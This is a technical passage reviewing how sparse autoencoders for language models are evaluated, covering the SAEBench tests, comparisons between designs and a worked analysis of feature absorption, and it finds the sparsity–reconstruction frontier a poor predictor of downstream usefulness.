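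This shortcut makes the test less like the practical problem. SHIFT is for people who have no gender labels that are independent of profession, but SCR uses such labels to choose the latents. Someone who had those labels could train on balanced data instead. SCR therefore measures whether the SAE has a small set of gender latents, but not whether a person could recognise them. Marks and colleagues had tried a similar shortcut as a comparison. Choosing 55 latents using gender labels gave the same accuracy on profession as human judgement (88.5 per cent), but lower accuracy on the worst of the four groups (62.9 against 76.0 per cent).

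Zeroing latents is also not quite the same as deleting them from the reconstruction. SAEBench computes the SAE's reconstruction error before the intervention and adds it back afterwards. If $L$ is the set of zeroed latents, the classifier receives

$$x' = \Big(\hat{x} - \sum_{i \in L} h_i d_i\Big) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - \sum_{i \in L} h_i d_i$$

which is the original activation vector minus the contributions of the chosen latents. An SAE with poor reconstruction thus doesn't lose points for distorting the rest of the vector. It can still lose points indirectly, because any gender information that it failed to reconstruct stays in $x'$ whichever latents the test zeroes. So a better frontier may help with SCR, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees it.

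The score compares three accuracies on the balanced test set:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after zeroing (ablation), and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. Suppose the biased classifier has an accuracy of 0.60 at predicting profession, zeroing 20 gender latents raises this to 0.74, and the directly trained classifier has an accuracy of 0.95. Then SCR is (0.74 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40, so zeroing the latents closed 40 per cent of the gap between the two classifiers. A negative score means zeroing reduced the biased classifier's accuracy.

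Karvonen and colleagues say that an SAE needs completeness and isolation to score well. Completeness means that a few latents capture the whole concept, and isolation means that different concepts have different latents. If gender is spread over 200 latents, zeroing 20 leaves most of the bias in place. If the gender latents also carry information about professions, zeroing them damages the answers it should improve. The result therefore depends on how many latents the test zeroes. SAEBench tries six numbers from 5 to 500 and mainly reports results for 20, few enough for a person to inspect.

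The test also needs a classifier that relies on both gender and profession. The two signals point to the same answer for male professors and female nurses, who make up half of the balanced test set. For the other half, every answer is right about one and wrong about the other. The accuracies for gender and profession therefore average at most 75 per cent, and a classifier that already relies heavily on one has little room to improve on it. This happened on Gemma-2-2B, where the classifier for professors and nurses got profession right 86 per cent of the time and gender only 64 per cent. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test on that model, zeroing profession latents to improve accuracy on gender, which rose to 83 per cent with the best SAE. The reversed test still measures whether the SAE separates the two concepts, but it isn't a useful form of debiasing.

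SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. In the Amazon pairs, review sentiment replaces gender.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that a researcher can make coincide, and few datasets have such texts. TPP needs only a dataset with several classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories.

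The procedure starts with one probe per class, each trained to tell its class from a mix of the others. For each class, the test picks the latents with the highest attribution scores, this time counting only latents that speak for the class and not those that speak against it. It zeroes them and measures the accuracy of every probe again. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ at the start, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the test has zeroed the latents of class $i$. TPP is a difference between two average drops in accuracy:

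$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Suppose all probes start at an accuracy of 0.95. Zeroing a class's own latents lowers its probe's accuracy to 0.70 on average, and zeroing another class's latents lowers it to 0.93. The drops are 0.25 and 0.02, so TPP is their difference, 0.23.

The formula printed in the SAEBench paper uses $A_{i,j} - A_j$ in both terms, which reverses the sign and would give this SAE a score of −0.23. But Karvonen and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that concepts have distinct latents, so they must have meant both terms as drops in accuracy.

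TPP tests isolation, because damage that affects all the probes equally does not raise an SAE's score. It also tests completeness, because a probe will keep most of its accuracy if the remaining latents still carry the concept. Unlike SCR, TPP does not divide by the best achievable result. If half the test texts belong to the class, a probe that has lost all its information will still have an accuracy of about 0.5 by chance, so the score in the example could hardly exceed 0.45.

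### Unlearning

The unlearning test comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They used the 1,273 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 questions with four options each. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes performance on WMDP as a stand-in for actual harmful knowledge and capabilities.

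SAEBench follows their procedure:

1. Measure how often each latent fires on biology text from WMDP and on general text from Wikipedia.
2. Discard every latent that fires on more than a set share of the general text, either 0.1 or 1 per cent of tokens.
3. Of the remaining latents, take the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology text.
4. While the model answers questions, clamp these latents, which means replacing their activation with a fixed negative number whenever they fire. The options are −25, −50, −100 and −200.

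The unlearning test tries 16 combinations of settings on each SAE. For each combination, it measures the model's accuracy on biology questions and on unrelated questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. It keeps only the combinations that preserve at least 0.99 of the unrelated accuracy, and takes the lowest biology accuracy among them. A lower biology accuracy means a better unlearning score. For example, a combination that cuts biology accuracy to 0.55 is excluded if it also cuts unrelated accuracy to 0.97, so the result may come from a milder combination that leaves biology accuracy at 0.80 and unrelated accuracy at 0.995.

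Both accuracies cover only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so it very likely knew the answers. One of Farrell and colleagues' models, gemma-2b-it, answered 560 of the biology questions correctly, but only 172 in every order.

The use of negative values makes this a different kind of test from SCR and TPP. Farrell and colleagues clamped a latent that fires on text about natural selection, mutation and fitness while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the latent to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall only when they clamped the latent to between −10 and −15, and at around −20 the model was just as confident in a wrong answer. Clamping a few latents to sufficiently negative values can therefore work even if other latents also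 carry the knowledge, so an SAE can do well on this test without capturing the concept completely.

The latents' directions may not always matter. As a control, Farrell and colleagues used the biology latents to detect when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents. On gemma-2-2b-it, this unlearned much less and did more damage. On gemma-2b-it, it worked as well as using the biology latents' own directions, so the biology latents in that model seem to have been useful mainly for detecting biology text.

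Of all the tests, unlearning looks closest to a practical task, but the benchmark version is narrow. Karvonen and colleagues measure unlearning only on biology because Gemma-2-2B does too poorly on other unlearning datasets. The method also changes only the model's activations, so the knowledge stays in its weights.

### RAVEL

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether an intervention on a language model can change one fact about something without disturbing related facts. For example, can it make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French?

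The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and copies some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris. It then decodes the result, puts it back into the model and has the model complete sentences about Paris. A mask of ones and zeros, trained on 7,000 labelled examples, determines which latents to copy. The final score is the average of how often the intended fact changes (the cause score) and how often the other facts stay the same (the isolation score). SAEBench uses cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Karvonen and colleagues also trained a method that learns its own directions from the labels. It scored 0.87, which gives a rough indication of what is achievable.

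Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. The model continues from the SAE's reconstruction alone, so reconstruction quality can directly affect the RAVEL score.

### The absorption score

The absorption score measures feature absorption on the first letters of words, where the correct label is known. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because the latent for "short" already includes the S direction.

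For each letter, the test trains a probe on the model's activations and treats its direction $p$ as the true feature. It then uses k-sparse probing to find the SAE's main latents for that letter, starting with the best one and adding another as long as each addition improves the classifier's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. On each word that the probe classifies correctly, the test adds up how much of the letter's direction comes from the main latents and how much from others:

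$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} h_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, the score for that word is 0.75. A word scores 0 if the main latents account for all of the letter's direction in the activation. The final score is the average over words, and Karvonen and colleagues usually plot one minus this average so that higher is better.

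Under the benchmark's settings, any latent other than the main ones counts as absorbing if its contribution is positive. This includes cases where the main latent fires weakly rather than not at all, or where several latents together supply the letter's direction, but it also counts latents that overlap with that direction by chance. The first release, in December 2024, was stricter: it counted only words on which the main latents failed and another latent supplied at least 40 per cent of the letter's direction. Absorption figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

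### Automated interpretability

All the tests so far depend on concepts that someone has labelled, so they examine only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Automated interpretability samples 1,000 latents from the whole dictionary, excluding dead ones. For each latent, the language model GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. GPT-4o mini then uses the description to predict which of 14 unmarked passages activate the latent. Two of these passages have the highest activations, two come from a sample weighted by activation, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

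If the latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random passages, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71 per cent of the time. Chanin measured an average score of 0.84 for the public JumpReLU SAE mentioned above, which is less impressive against this 0.71 baseline than against the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

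## Do the autoencoders with the best frontier win on downstream tests?

The autoencoders with the best frontier mostly don't win on downstream tests. In the main SAEBench comparison, BatchTopK has the best frontier, but Matryoshka, which ranks fifth, leads on five of the seven downstream tests. A bad frontier is more informative than a good one, because the basic design comes last both on the frontier and on four of the tests.

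### The main comparison

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs: ReLU (their name for the basic design), gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and p-anneal. P-anneal replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of $h_i^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 towards 0 during training, so the penalty approaches a count of the active latents. The trained model is an ordinary ReLU SAE.

They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. There are 252 combinations, and the finished suite has over 200 SAEs. All of them were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in score. Wider SAEs need more compute for the same number of tokens, which affects comparisons between widths but not between designs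 of the same width.

Most of their conclusions are about SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, where the designs differ most. They write in the paper that smaller SAEs show similar trends, but in the accompanying March 2025 post they say that Matryoshka's advantage may shrink or vanish at smaller widths.

The designs' order on the frontier, measured by loss recovered, depends on L0. Below an L0 of 100, the designs separate clearly, ranking from best to worst as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences fade, and only p-anneal and ReLU remain clearly behind.

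The downstream ranking differs from the frontier ranking. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka scores best on absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and k-sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues put its lead on SCR and absorption at 30 to 40 per cent. Its lead on k-sparse probing is doubtful, because the post describes Matryoshka as only "near best" on that test and all the SAEs score within a narrow range.

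The cleanest comparison is between BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which differ only in Matryoshka's nested loss. Adding this loss moves the design from first to fifth place on the frontier but improves its scores on up to five downstream tests. If the frontier were a good predictor of how useful the latents are, this change should have made them less useful.

We can compare all 21 pairs of the seven designs in the same way. For each pair, the question is whether the design with the better frontier (below an L0 of 100) also does better on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, the four tests with the clearest differences.

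| Pair, better frontier first | Number of pairs | Order on the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any other design, then ReLU | 6 | Same |
| Matryoshka, then p-anneal | 1 | Same |
| BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU or gated, then Matryoshka | 4 | Opposite |
| Gated, then p-anneal | 1 | Opposite on absorption |
| Any other pair | 9 | Hard to separate |

On absorption, seven pairs of designs have the same order as on the frontier, five have the opposite order, and nine are too close to rank. Six of the seven agreements involve ReLU. Among the other six designs, only six pairs have a clear order, and the frontier correctly predicts just one of them.

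A weakness of this count is that four of the five disagreements come from one design, Matryoshka. Its inventors accepted a worse frontier in order to reduce absorption, so it isn't a random draw from the designs people might try. Without Matryoshka, the comparison would show little more than that ReLU is worst and that gated and p-anneal swap places on absorption.

Karvonen and colleagues say in the post that TopK, BatchTopK, p-anneal, gated and JumpReLU SAEs are often difficult to tell apart on their tests, although the inventors of these designs had mainly tried to improve reconstruction. The designs' sparsity–reconstruction frontiers differ clearly at low L0. Either the gains in reconstruction did little to improve the latents, or the tests are too noisy to detect the effect. In both cases, someone choosing among these five designs has little reason to expect the one with the best frontier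 to be more useful.

The paper gives no correlation coefficient between loss recovered and any downstream score. With only seven designs, a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so even a fairly strong relationship could easily miss significance. Chanin later averaged the rank correlations over all pairs of informative SAEBench scores and got +0.44 across four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at two L0 values) and +0.08 across four variants of Matryoshka. These averages include pairs of downstream scores as well as pairs with a reconstruction score, so they don't measure how well the frontier alone predicts downstream results. They do suggest that the frontier is not the only score that ranks SAEs differently from the rest.

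Karvonen and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the published paper that gains on measures like the frontier "do not reliably translate to better practical performance". "Reliably" fits their data, because switching from ReLU to any newer design improves both the frontier and the scores on four tests. "Practical" fits less well, because several of the tests are far from real tasks.

### Where ReLU holds its own

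ReLU has a poor frontier and is clearly worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, but not on the remaining tests.

On one-latent probing, the best scores come from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. Few people would choose such an SAE, since most work uses L0 values between 20 and 200. But the frontier would have misled a user who only wanted single latents that detect labelled concepts, because ReLU is still behind on it at these L0 values. Every SAE in the suite clearly beats raw activations, and the differences between designs are small by comparison, which limits how much we can conclude from this result.

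ReLU SAEs perform comparably to the newer designs on unlearning, the test closest to a practical task, so the newer designs' better frontiers made no clear difference on it. But an SAE can do well on this test without completely capturing the subject being unlearned.

Matryoshka is also often no longer the best design downstream when L0 is above 200. The strong mismatch between the two rankings is therefore limited to the L0 range that most people use. Outside that range, most designs' curves run close together, so the frontier does less to distinguish them.

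### The result on a smaller model

Reconstruction trends across the designs are similar on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. But results on the tests that depend on labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, k-sparse probing and absorption) differ substantially between the two models, and Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappears on Pythia-160M.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model. They assume in their tests that the model robustly represents concepts such as spelling, professions and gender, but a model with 160 million parameters may represent these only weakly, in which case an SAE couldn't isolate them. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it. One test would be to check whether Matryoshka's advantage returns for concepts that Pythia-160M does represent well. They use the explanation to justify concentrating on Gemma-2-2B, which they consider closer to real use.

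The result weakens the claim that Matryoshka is simply a better design with a worse frontier, because that claim now rests mainly on one layer of one model. But it strengthens the case against the frontier as a predictor, because a predictor should also work on a model where nobody has run the downstream tests yet. If the reconstruction trends stay the same across models while the downstream patterns change, the frontier can't determine those patterns.

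### A finding that reversed

The first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, appeared to provide a much stronger argument against the frontier. Karvonen and colleagues compared their own ReLU and TopK SAEs with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They found the least absorption in the ReLU SAEs and wrote that the field, in optimising the frontier, had adopted JumpReLU and TopK, "which significantly worsened feature absorption".

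By March 2025 the finding had reversed, and ReLU had the highest absorption of all the designs. For the new suite, they had replaced their ReLU training method, which followed Bricken and colleagues, with an improved one that Anthropic published in April 2024. After some inspection, they concluded that the low absorption in the first release came from the large share of dead latents in those SAEs. An SAE with many dead latents has fewer specific latents that could take over from a general one, so it behaves somewhat like a narrower SAE.

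The training fix may not account for the whole reversal, because Karvonen and colleagues also made the absorption score less strict between the two releases. They credit the training change and do not separate the two effects. As they pointed out at the time, the first comparison also included Gemma Scope SAEs that had trained much longer than the others, which is a problem because absorption increases with training.

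In the corrected results, ReLU has both the worst frontier and the worst absorption, which is the opposite of the original argument. A training change unrelated to the design's basic idea moved ReLU from one end of the ranking to the other. Some of the smaller differences in the March 2025 results, such as p-anneal's advantage over gated on absorption, could be equally sensitive to the training recipe. This is less of a concern for Matryoshka's large margins over BatchTopK, because the two designs share nearly all of their training method.

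### Better reconstruction within one design

Even if the frontier is a poor guide for choosing between designs, it might still help in choosing settings within one. For example, someone who has settled on JumpReLU could use reconstruction to choose the width, the L0 and the length of training. The results differ for these three choices.

| Score | More latents | Higher L0 | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
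| Loss recovered | Better | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Worse | Better |
| Absorption | Worse; only slightly for Matryoshka | Better | Worse |
| SCR | Worse for most designs; better for Matryoshka | Best at moderate values | Mixed |
| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope | Better | Mixed |
| k-sparse probing | Depends on the layer | Best at moderate values | Better |

Widening the autoencoders from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improves loss recovered for all seven designs and generally improves automated interpretability. But absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR also gets worse for most designs when the test zeroes a fixed number of latents, while Matryoshka generally improves. Karvonen and colleagues averaged these results over L0 values from 40 to 200. Because the designs have different L0 values within that range, the averages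 show how width affects each design but can't be used to rank them against each other.

This is clearer evidence than the comparison between designs that the frontier can fail to predict downstream scores, because the design stays the same. Reconstruction at a given L0 improves, but two of the scores fall.

Wider SAEs may score lower on SCR because the test zeroes too small a share of their latents. Zeroing 20 latents changes a much smaller share of an SAE with 65,000 latents than of one with 4,000, so a wide SAE may need more latents zeroed to remove the same bias. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents while zeroing between 5 and 500 latents. In the main text, they write that the designs without nested dictionaries still do worse when wider, however many latents are zeroed, and suggest that latents splitting or absorbing one another may be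 responsible.

In the caption of the chart they cite for this, however, they write that both ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs improve with width, although ReLU has the lowest SCR scores and Matryoshka the highest. This contradicts the main text, because ReLU SAEs have no nested dictionaries. If the caption is correct, SCR can improve with width without a nested loss. The conclusion about the frontier changes less, because BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs would still reconstruct better and score worse as they get wider.

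The December 2024 results for TopK are broadly similar. At low L0, narrower SAEs did clearly better when the test zeroed a small fixed number of latents. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed up to 500 latents to be zeroed and took the best result, they still saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs. Zeroing more latents may therefore reduce the disadvantage of wider SAEs, but their better reconstruction did not give them clearly higher scores.

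Karvonen and colleagues also evaluated much wider SAEs, the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, which have 16,000 to 1 million latents. They tested them on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On both models, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved consistently with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. Choosing the SAE with 1 million latents for its reconstruction would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for those last three tests.

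For some tests, the layer matters more than the width. Unlearning worked best in earlier layers, and its scores were close to zero at every width in the last layer evaluated in each model (layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B). K-sparse probing worked better in later layers. In the December 2024 results, wider SAEs were strictly worse at k-sparse probing in early layers of Gemma-2-2B, but the results were mixed in later layers. Reconstruction improved with width in all of these cases, so it did not predict which layers or tasks would benefit from wider SAEs.

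**L0.** Raising L0 only moves an SAE along its frontier, but the downstream scores move too, and not all in the same direction.

A higher L0 comes with less absorption and better scores on RAVEL and TPP, which are both highest at an L0 above 400. This surprised Karvonen and colleagues, since most researchers consider such values too high for interpretable latents. They hypothesise that a very sparse SAE must combine several concepts in each active latent. Automated interpretability scores tend to be better at a low L0. Scores on SCR and k-sparse probing are often best in between, even though SCR is closely related to TPP. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

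These effects would distort any simple correlation between reconstruction and usefulness. If someone pooled SAEs of one design with L0 values from 20 to 640, loss recovered would correlate positively with TPP and RAVEL, and negatively with automated interpretability, because all of them change with L0. The correlations at a fixed L0 could be quite different.

The best evidence for the frontier comes from varying training length, because reconstruction and the quality of the latents improve together as training continues. Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents before training and after 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. Many scores reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and then kept improving slowly. In the December 2024 release, they also found that scores rose with training on average, though some levelled off much earlier than others.

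Absorption is an exception, since it got worse with training in the December 2024 results. SCR and TPP may be exceptions too. Chanin trained four SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens and found that scores for probing, RAVEL and automated interpretability improved. But SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs in most settings, and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs when the test zeroed 50 or more latents. These drops could reflect worse latents or a fault in the two tests. Reconstruction is probably a reasonable first check of whether an SAE has trained long enough, but it won't reveal growing absorption.

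### Training directly for better predictions

Researchers train most SAEs to minimise squared error but often judge them by loss recovered. Training on the model's predictions as well is a natural way to improve the frontier. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested whether two versions of this idea help on downstream tests.

The first is a short fine-tuning stage. After ordinary training, the SAE learns for another 15 to 25 million tokens with the loss

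$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. Karvonen resets $\alpha$ on every batch to the ratio of the squared error to the KL term. The two terms then have equal size, and their average equals the original squared error, so an existing sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight.

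Fine-tuning cut the added next-token loss by 20 to 50 per cent. For example, an SAE that had raised the loss by 0.20 would raise it by 0.10 to 0.16 after fine-tuning. This improved the frontier considerably with only a few per cent of the usual training.

The downstream results were mixed, and they differed between designs. Karvonen fine-tuned ReLU and TopK SAEs from the SAEBench suite on Gemma-2-2B:

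- ReLU SAEs improved substantially on k-sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP.
- TopK SAEs changed less and less consistently. They improved on SCR and TPP and got worse on RAVEL and unlearning.

The TopK and ReLU SAEs moved in the same direction on the frontier, but their downstream scores mostly changed in opposite directions. Karvonen adjusted the sparsity penalty of the ReLU SAEs to keep L0 steady, so a change in L0 probably doesn't explain their results. Choosing the best number of latents to zero for each SAE made the SCR and TPP gains larger for TopK but left the ReLU scores lower than before.

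Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs changed more because they had more to correct. They reconstruct worse to begin with, and the L1 penalty shrinks their activations. That could explain the larger changes, but not why SCR fell.

Another of his experiments shows that loss recovered can improve without any change in the latents' activations. He added a small trainable linear layer to the output of a TopK SAE, changing the reconstruction from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are narrow matrices. This alone achieved roughly 60 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning. The layer doesn't change the encoder, so every latent still fires on the same tokens with the same strength. The SAE's k-sparse probing score must therefore stay the same while its frontier improves.

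Karvonen found little further gain when he added the layer to an SAE he had already fine-tuned. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an easily corrected source of error in the model's predictions. If so, much of the frontier gain from fine-tuning comes from correcting the output, which doesn't require better latents.

The second version is end-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses the KL term from the start and takes roughly four times the compute of ordinary training. Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents this way on Gemma-2-2B, for 500 million tokens, and compared them with SAEs that used the KL term only for the last 25 million. At L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, the short fine-tuning gave equal or better next-token loss. At an L0 of 20, its loss was worse and it had not fully converged.

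The end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR, although the next-token losses were similar. This is the clearest case of two training methods for the same design reaching about the same point on the frontier but producing latents of different quality, at least as SAEBench measures it.

Karvonen mainly suspects the order of the data. Ordinary SAE training shuffles activations from many texts, but computing the KL term requires whole passages, so neighbouring tokens end up in the same batch. There are two reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. All the SAEs in this comparison, including those trained mostly on squared error, learned from the same unshuffled data in the same order. And when Karvonen fine-tuned TopK SAEs with batches of 32 passages instead of 2, which should make the activations in each batch less correlated, the downstream scores hardly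 changed. Neither reason is decisive, because unshuffled data might harm end-to-end training more than the other methods, and he did not repeat the batch-size test with end-to-end training.

He also says the tests may be at fault. SAEBench may favour representations that are less entangled than the model's own. End-to-end SAEs could then be more faithful to what the model computes and still score lower. If so, someone studying the model's internal computation would have a good reason to train SAEs on predictions. The reason is weaker for someone who wants to remove a bias with a few latents, because SCR measures something close to that directly.

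### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report a more encouraging case. They start from the relation between a latent's encoder weights $w_i$ and its direction $d_i$. In trained SAEs, the inner product $w_i \cdot d_i$ tends to be either near 1 or near 0, and they regard the latents near 0 as artefacts of training. Their method forces the product to equal 1 for every latent by computing the encoder weights from a free vector $v_i$:

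$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|_2^2}\, d_i$$

Multiplying both sides by $d_i$ confirms that the result is always 1. So if an activation vector is $a$ times the latent's direction, applying the encoder weights to it gives exactly $a$, ignoring the offsets.

Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on 50 million tokens, using the same two models, layers and widths as SAEBench. For ReLU SAEs, the method improved reconstruction at every width and sparsity level they tested and reduced the share of dead latents to nearly zero. For TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, they report improvements only in what they call the low-sparsity regime.

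They ran one downstream test, SCR, on SAEs with 65,000 latents. Aligned training had the better frontier on both models, and on Pythia-160M it also improved the SCR score at every L0. On Gemma-2-2B, it improved the score only above an L0 of about 110, and the gain grew as L0 rose. At lower L0s, which include much of the range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend, it scored slightly below ordinary training.

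To explain the pattern on Gemma-2-2B, they suggest that alignment helps more as the SAE has to be "more selective about which features it activates". This doesn't fit the pattern, because a higher L0 means that more latents are active and the SAE is less selective. Their abstract also claims Pareto improvements on "the SAEBench benchmarks", which is too strong because the method does slightly worse on SCR at low L0 and they report no scores on the other downstream tests.

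There is some indirect evidence about interpretability. Across the latents of an existing SAE, $w_i \cdot d_i$ had a correlation of 0.32 with an automated interpretability score, which accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation. This correlation does not show that forcing the product to 1 makes a latent easier to interpret, since the product might only result from whatever makes some latents better than others.

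Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison with 500 million tokens, and aligned training still reconstructed better than both their own baseline and SAEs from the SAEBench suite. They measured only reconstruction and the share of live latents in this longer comparison, so it is unclear whether the SCR gains persist with ten times as much training. Absorption would be the most useful score to add, because much of aligned training's appeal comes from eliminating dead latents, and Karvonen and colleagues say a difference in dead latents made ReLU's absorption look low in December 2024.

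## Why can a better frontier come with worse features?

A better frontier can come with worse features because an SAE can use fewer active latents by merging features that occur together. One latent then writes two features at once, and reconstruction doesn't suffer as long as the features do appear together. A case with two features is enough to show how this damages probing and SCR.

### Absorption with two features

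Suppose a model has a parent feature $p$, such as "starts with S", and a child feature $c$, such as "is the word 'short'". The parent is present on 40 per cent of tokens, and the child on 10 per cent, always together with the parent. Both features have size 1, and they are orthogonal. The activation vector is $p$ on 30 per cent of tokens, $p + c$ on 10 per cent, and zero on the remaining 60 per cent.

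A faithful dictionary has one latent for $p$ and one for $c$. An absorbed dictionary has a parent latent that fires only when $p$ is present without $c$, and an absorbing latent that writes $p + c$ by itself.

| | Faithful | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on $p + c$ | 2 | 1 |
| L0 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
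| Parent cases that the parent latent finds | 100% | 75% |

The absorbed dictionary has the better frontier. No error-free code can have a lower L0, since every token with $p$ needs at least one active latent. To match its L0, the faithful dictionary would have to drop one of its two latents wherever both features are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.1.

The absorbed dictionary does worse at one-latent probing. Its parent latent never fires on tokens without $p$ but misses a quarter of the tokens with $p$, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on tokens with and without the concept) is (75 + 100)/2 = 87.5 per cent. The faithful latent scores 100. A probe with two latents would score 100 with either dictionary, so absorption lowers the score only at $k = 1$. SAEBench may understate the damage because it averages each latent over a whole text, and a text with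 several parent tokens can still give a clear signal when the latent misses some of them.

In SCR, zeroing the parent latent removes $p$ where it occurs alone but not where $c$ also fires, so a classifier with an unwanted reliance on $p$ stays biased on those tokens. Zeroing the absorbing latent as well removes the rest of $p$, but also removes $c$, which the classifier may need. With the faithful dictionary, $p$ can be removed everywhere without removing $c$.

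If a parent feature had only one child, SCR would at least find both latents, because its attribution formula gives the parent latent a score of 0.75 and the absorbing latent 0.25. But a real parent can have hundreds of children, each with a tiny score, and SCR usually zeroes only 20 latents, which is too few to cover them all.

### Why training favours absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and proved that it lowers the basic SAE's loss. Their proof uses a dial $\delta$ that runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbed). The parent latent has encoder weights $p - \delta c$ and direction $p$. The child latent has encoder weights $c$ and direction $c + \delta p$. On a token with both features, the parent latent's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the child latent's is 1, so the reconstruction is

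$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is perfect at every setting of the dial. In the example, the average L1 penalty (before the coefficient $\lambda$) is

$$0.3 + 0.1\,(2 - \delta) = 0.5 - 0.1\,\delta$$

so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

The proof omits the encoder's and decoder's offsets and covers only this one family of weights. It also allows the absorbing latent's direction to be longer than 1, which the basic design forbids. The result still holds when the direction has length 1. The absorbing latent then needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to produce $p + c$, and the penalty at full absorption is 0.44, which is below 0.5.

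L0 stays at 0.5 until $\delta$ reaches 1, because both latents remain active on $p + c$, and then drops to 0.4. Controlling L0 directly therefore still creates an incentive for full absorption, but not one that grows gradually with $\delta$. Even so, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including the newer JumpReLU and TopK designs.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's size varied in a toy model, the parent latent still fired alongside the child, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. It was correcting the absorbing latent, which can only write parent and child in a fixed proportion. When the parent's size fell to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, so a strict hierarchy isn't necessary.

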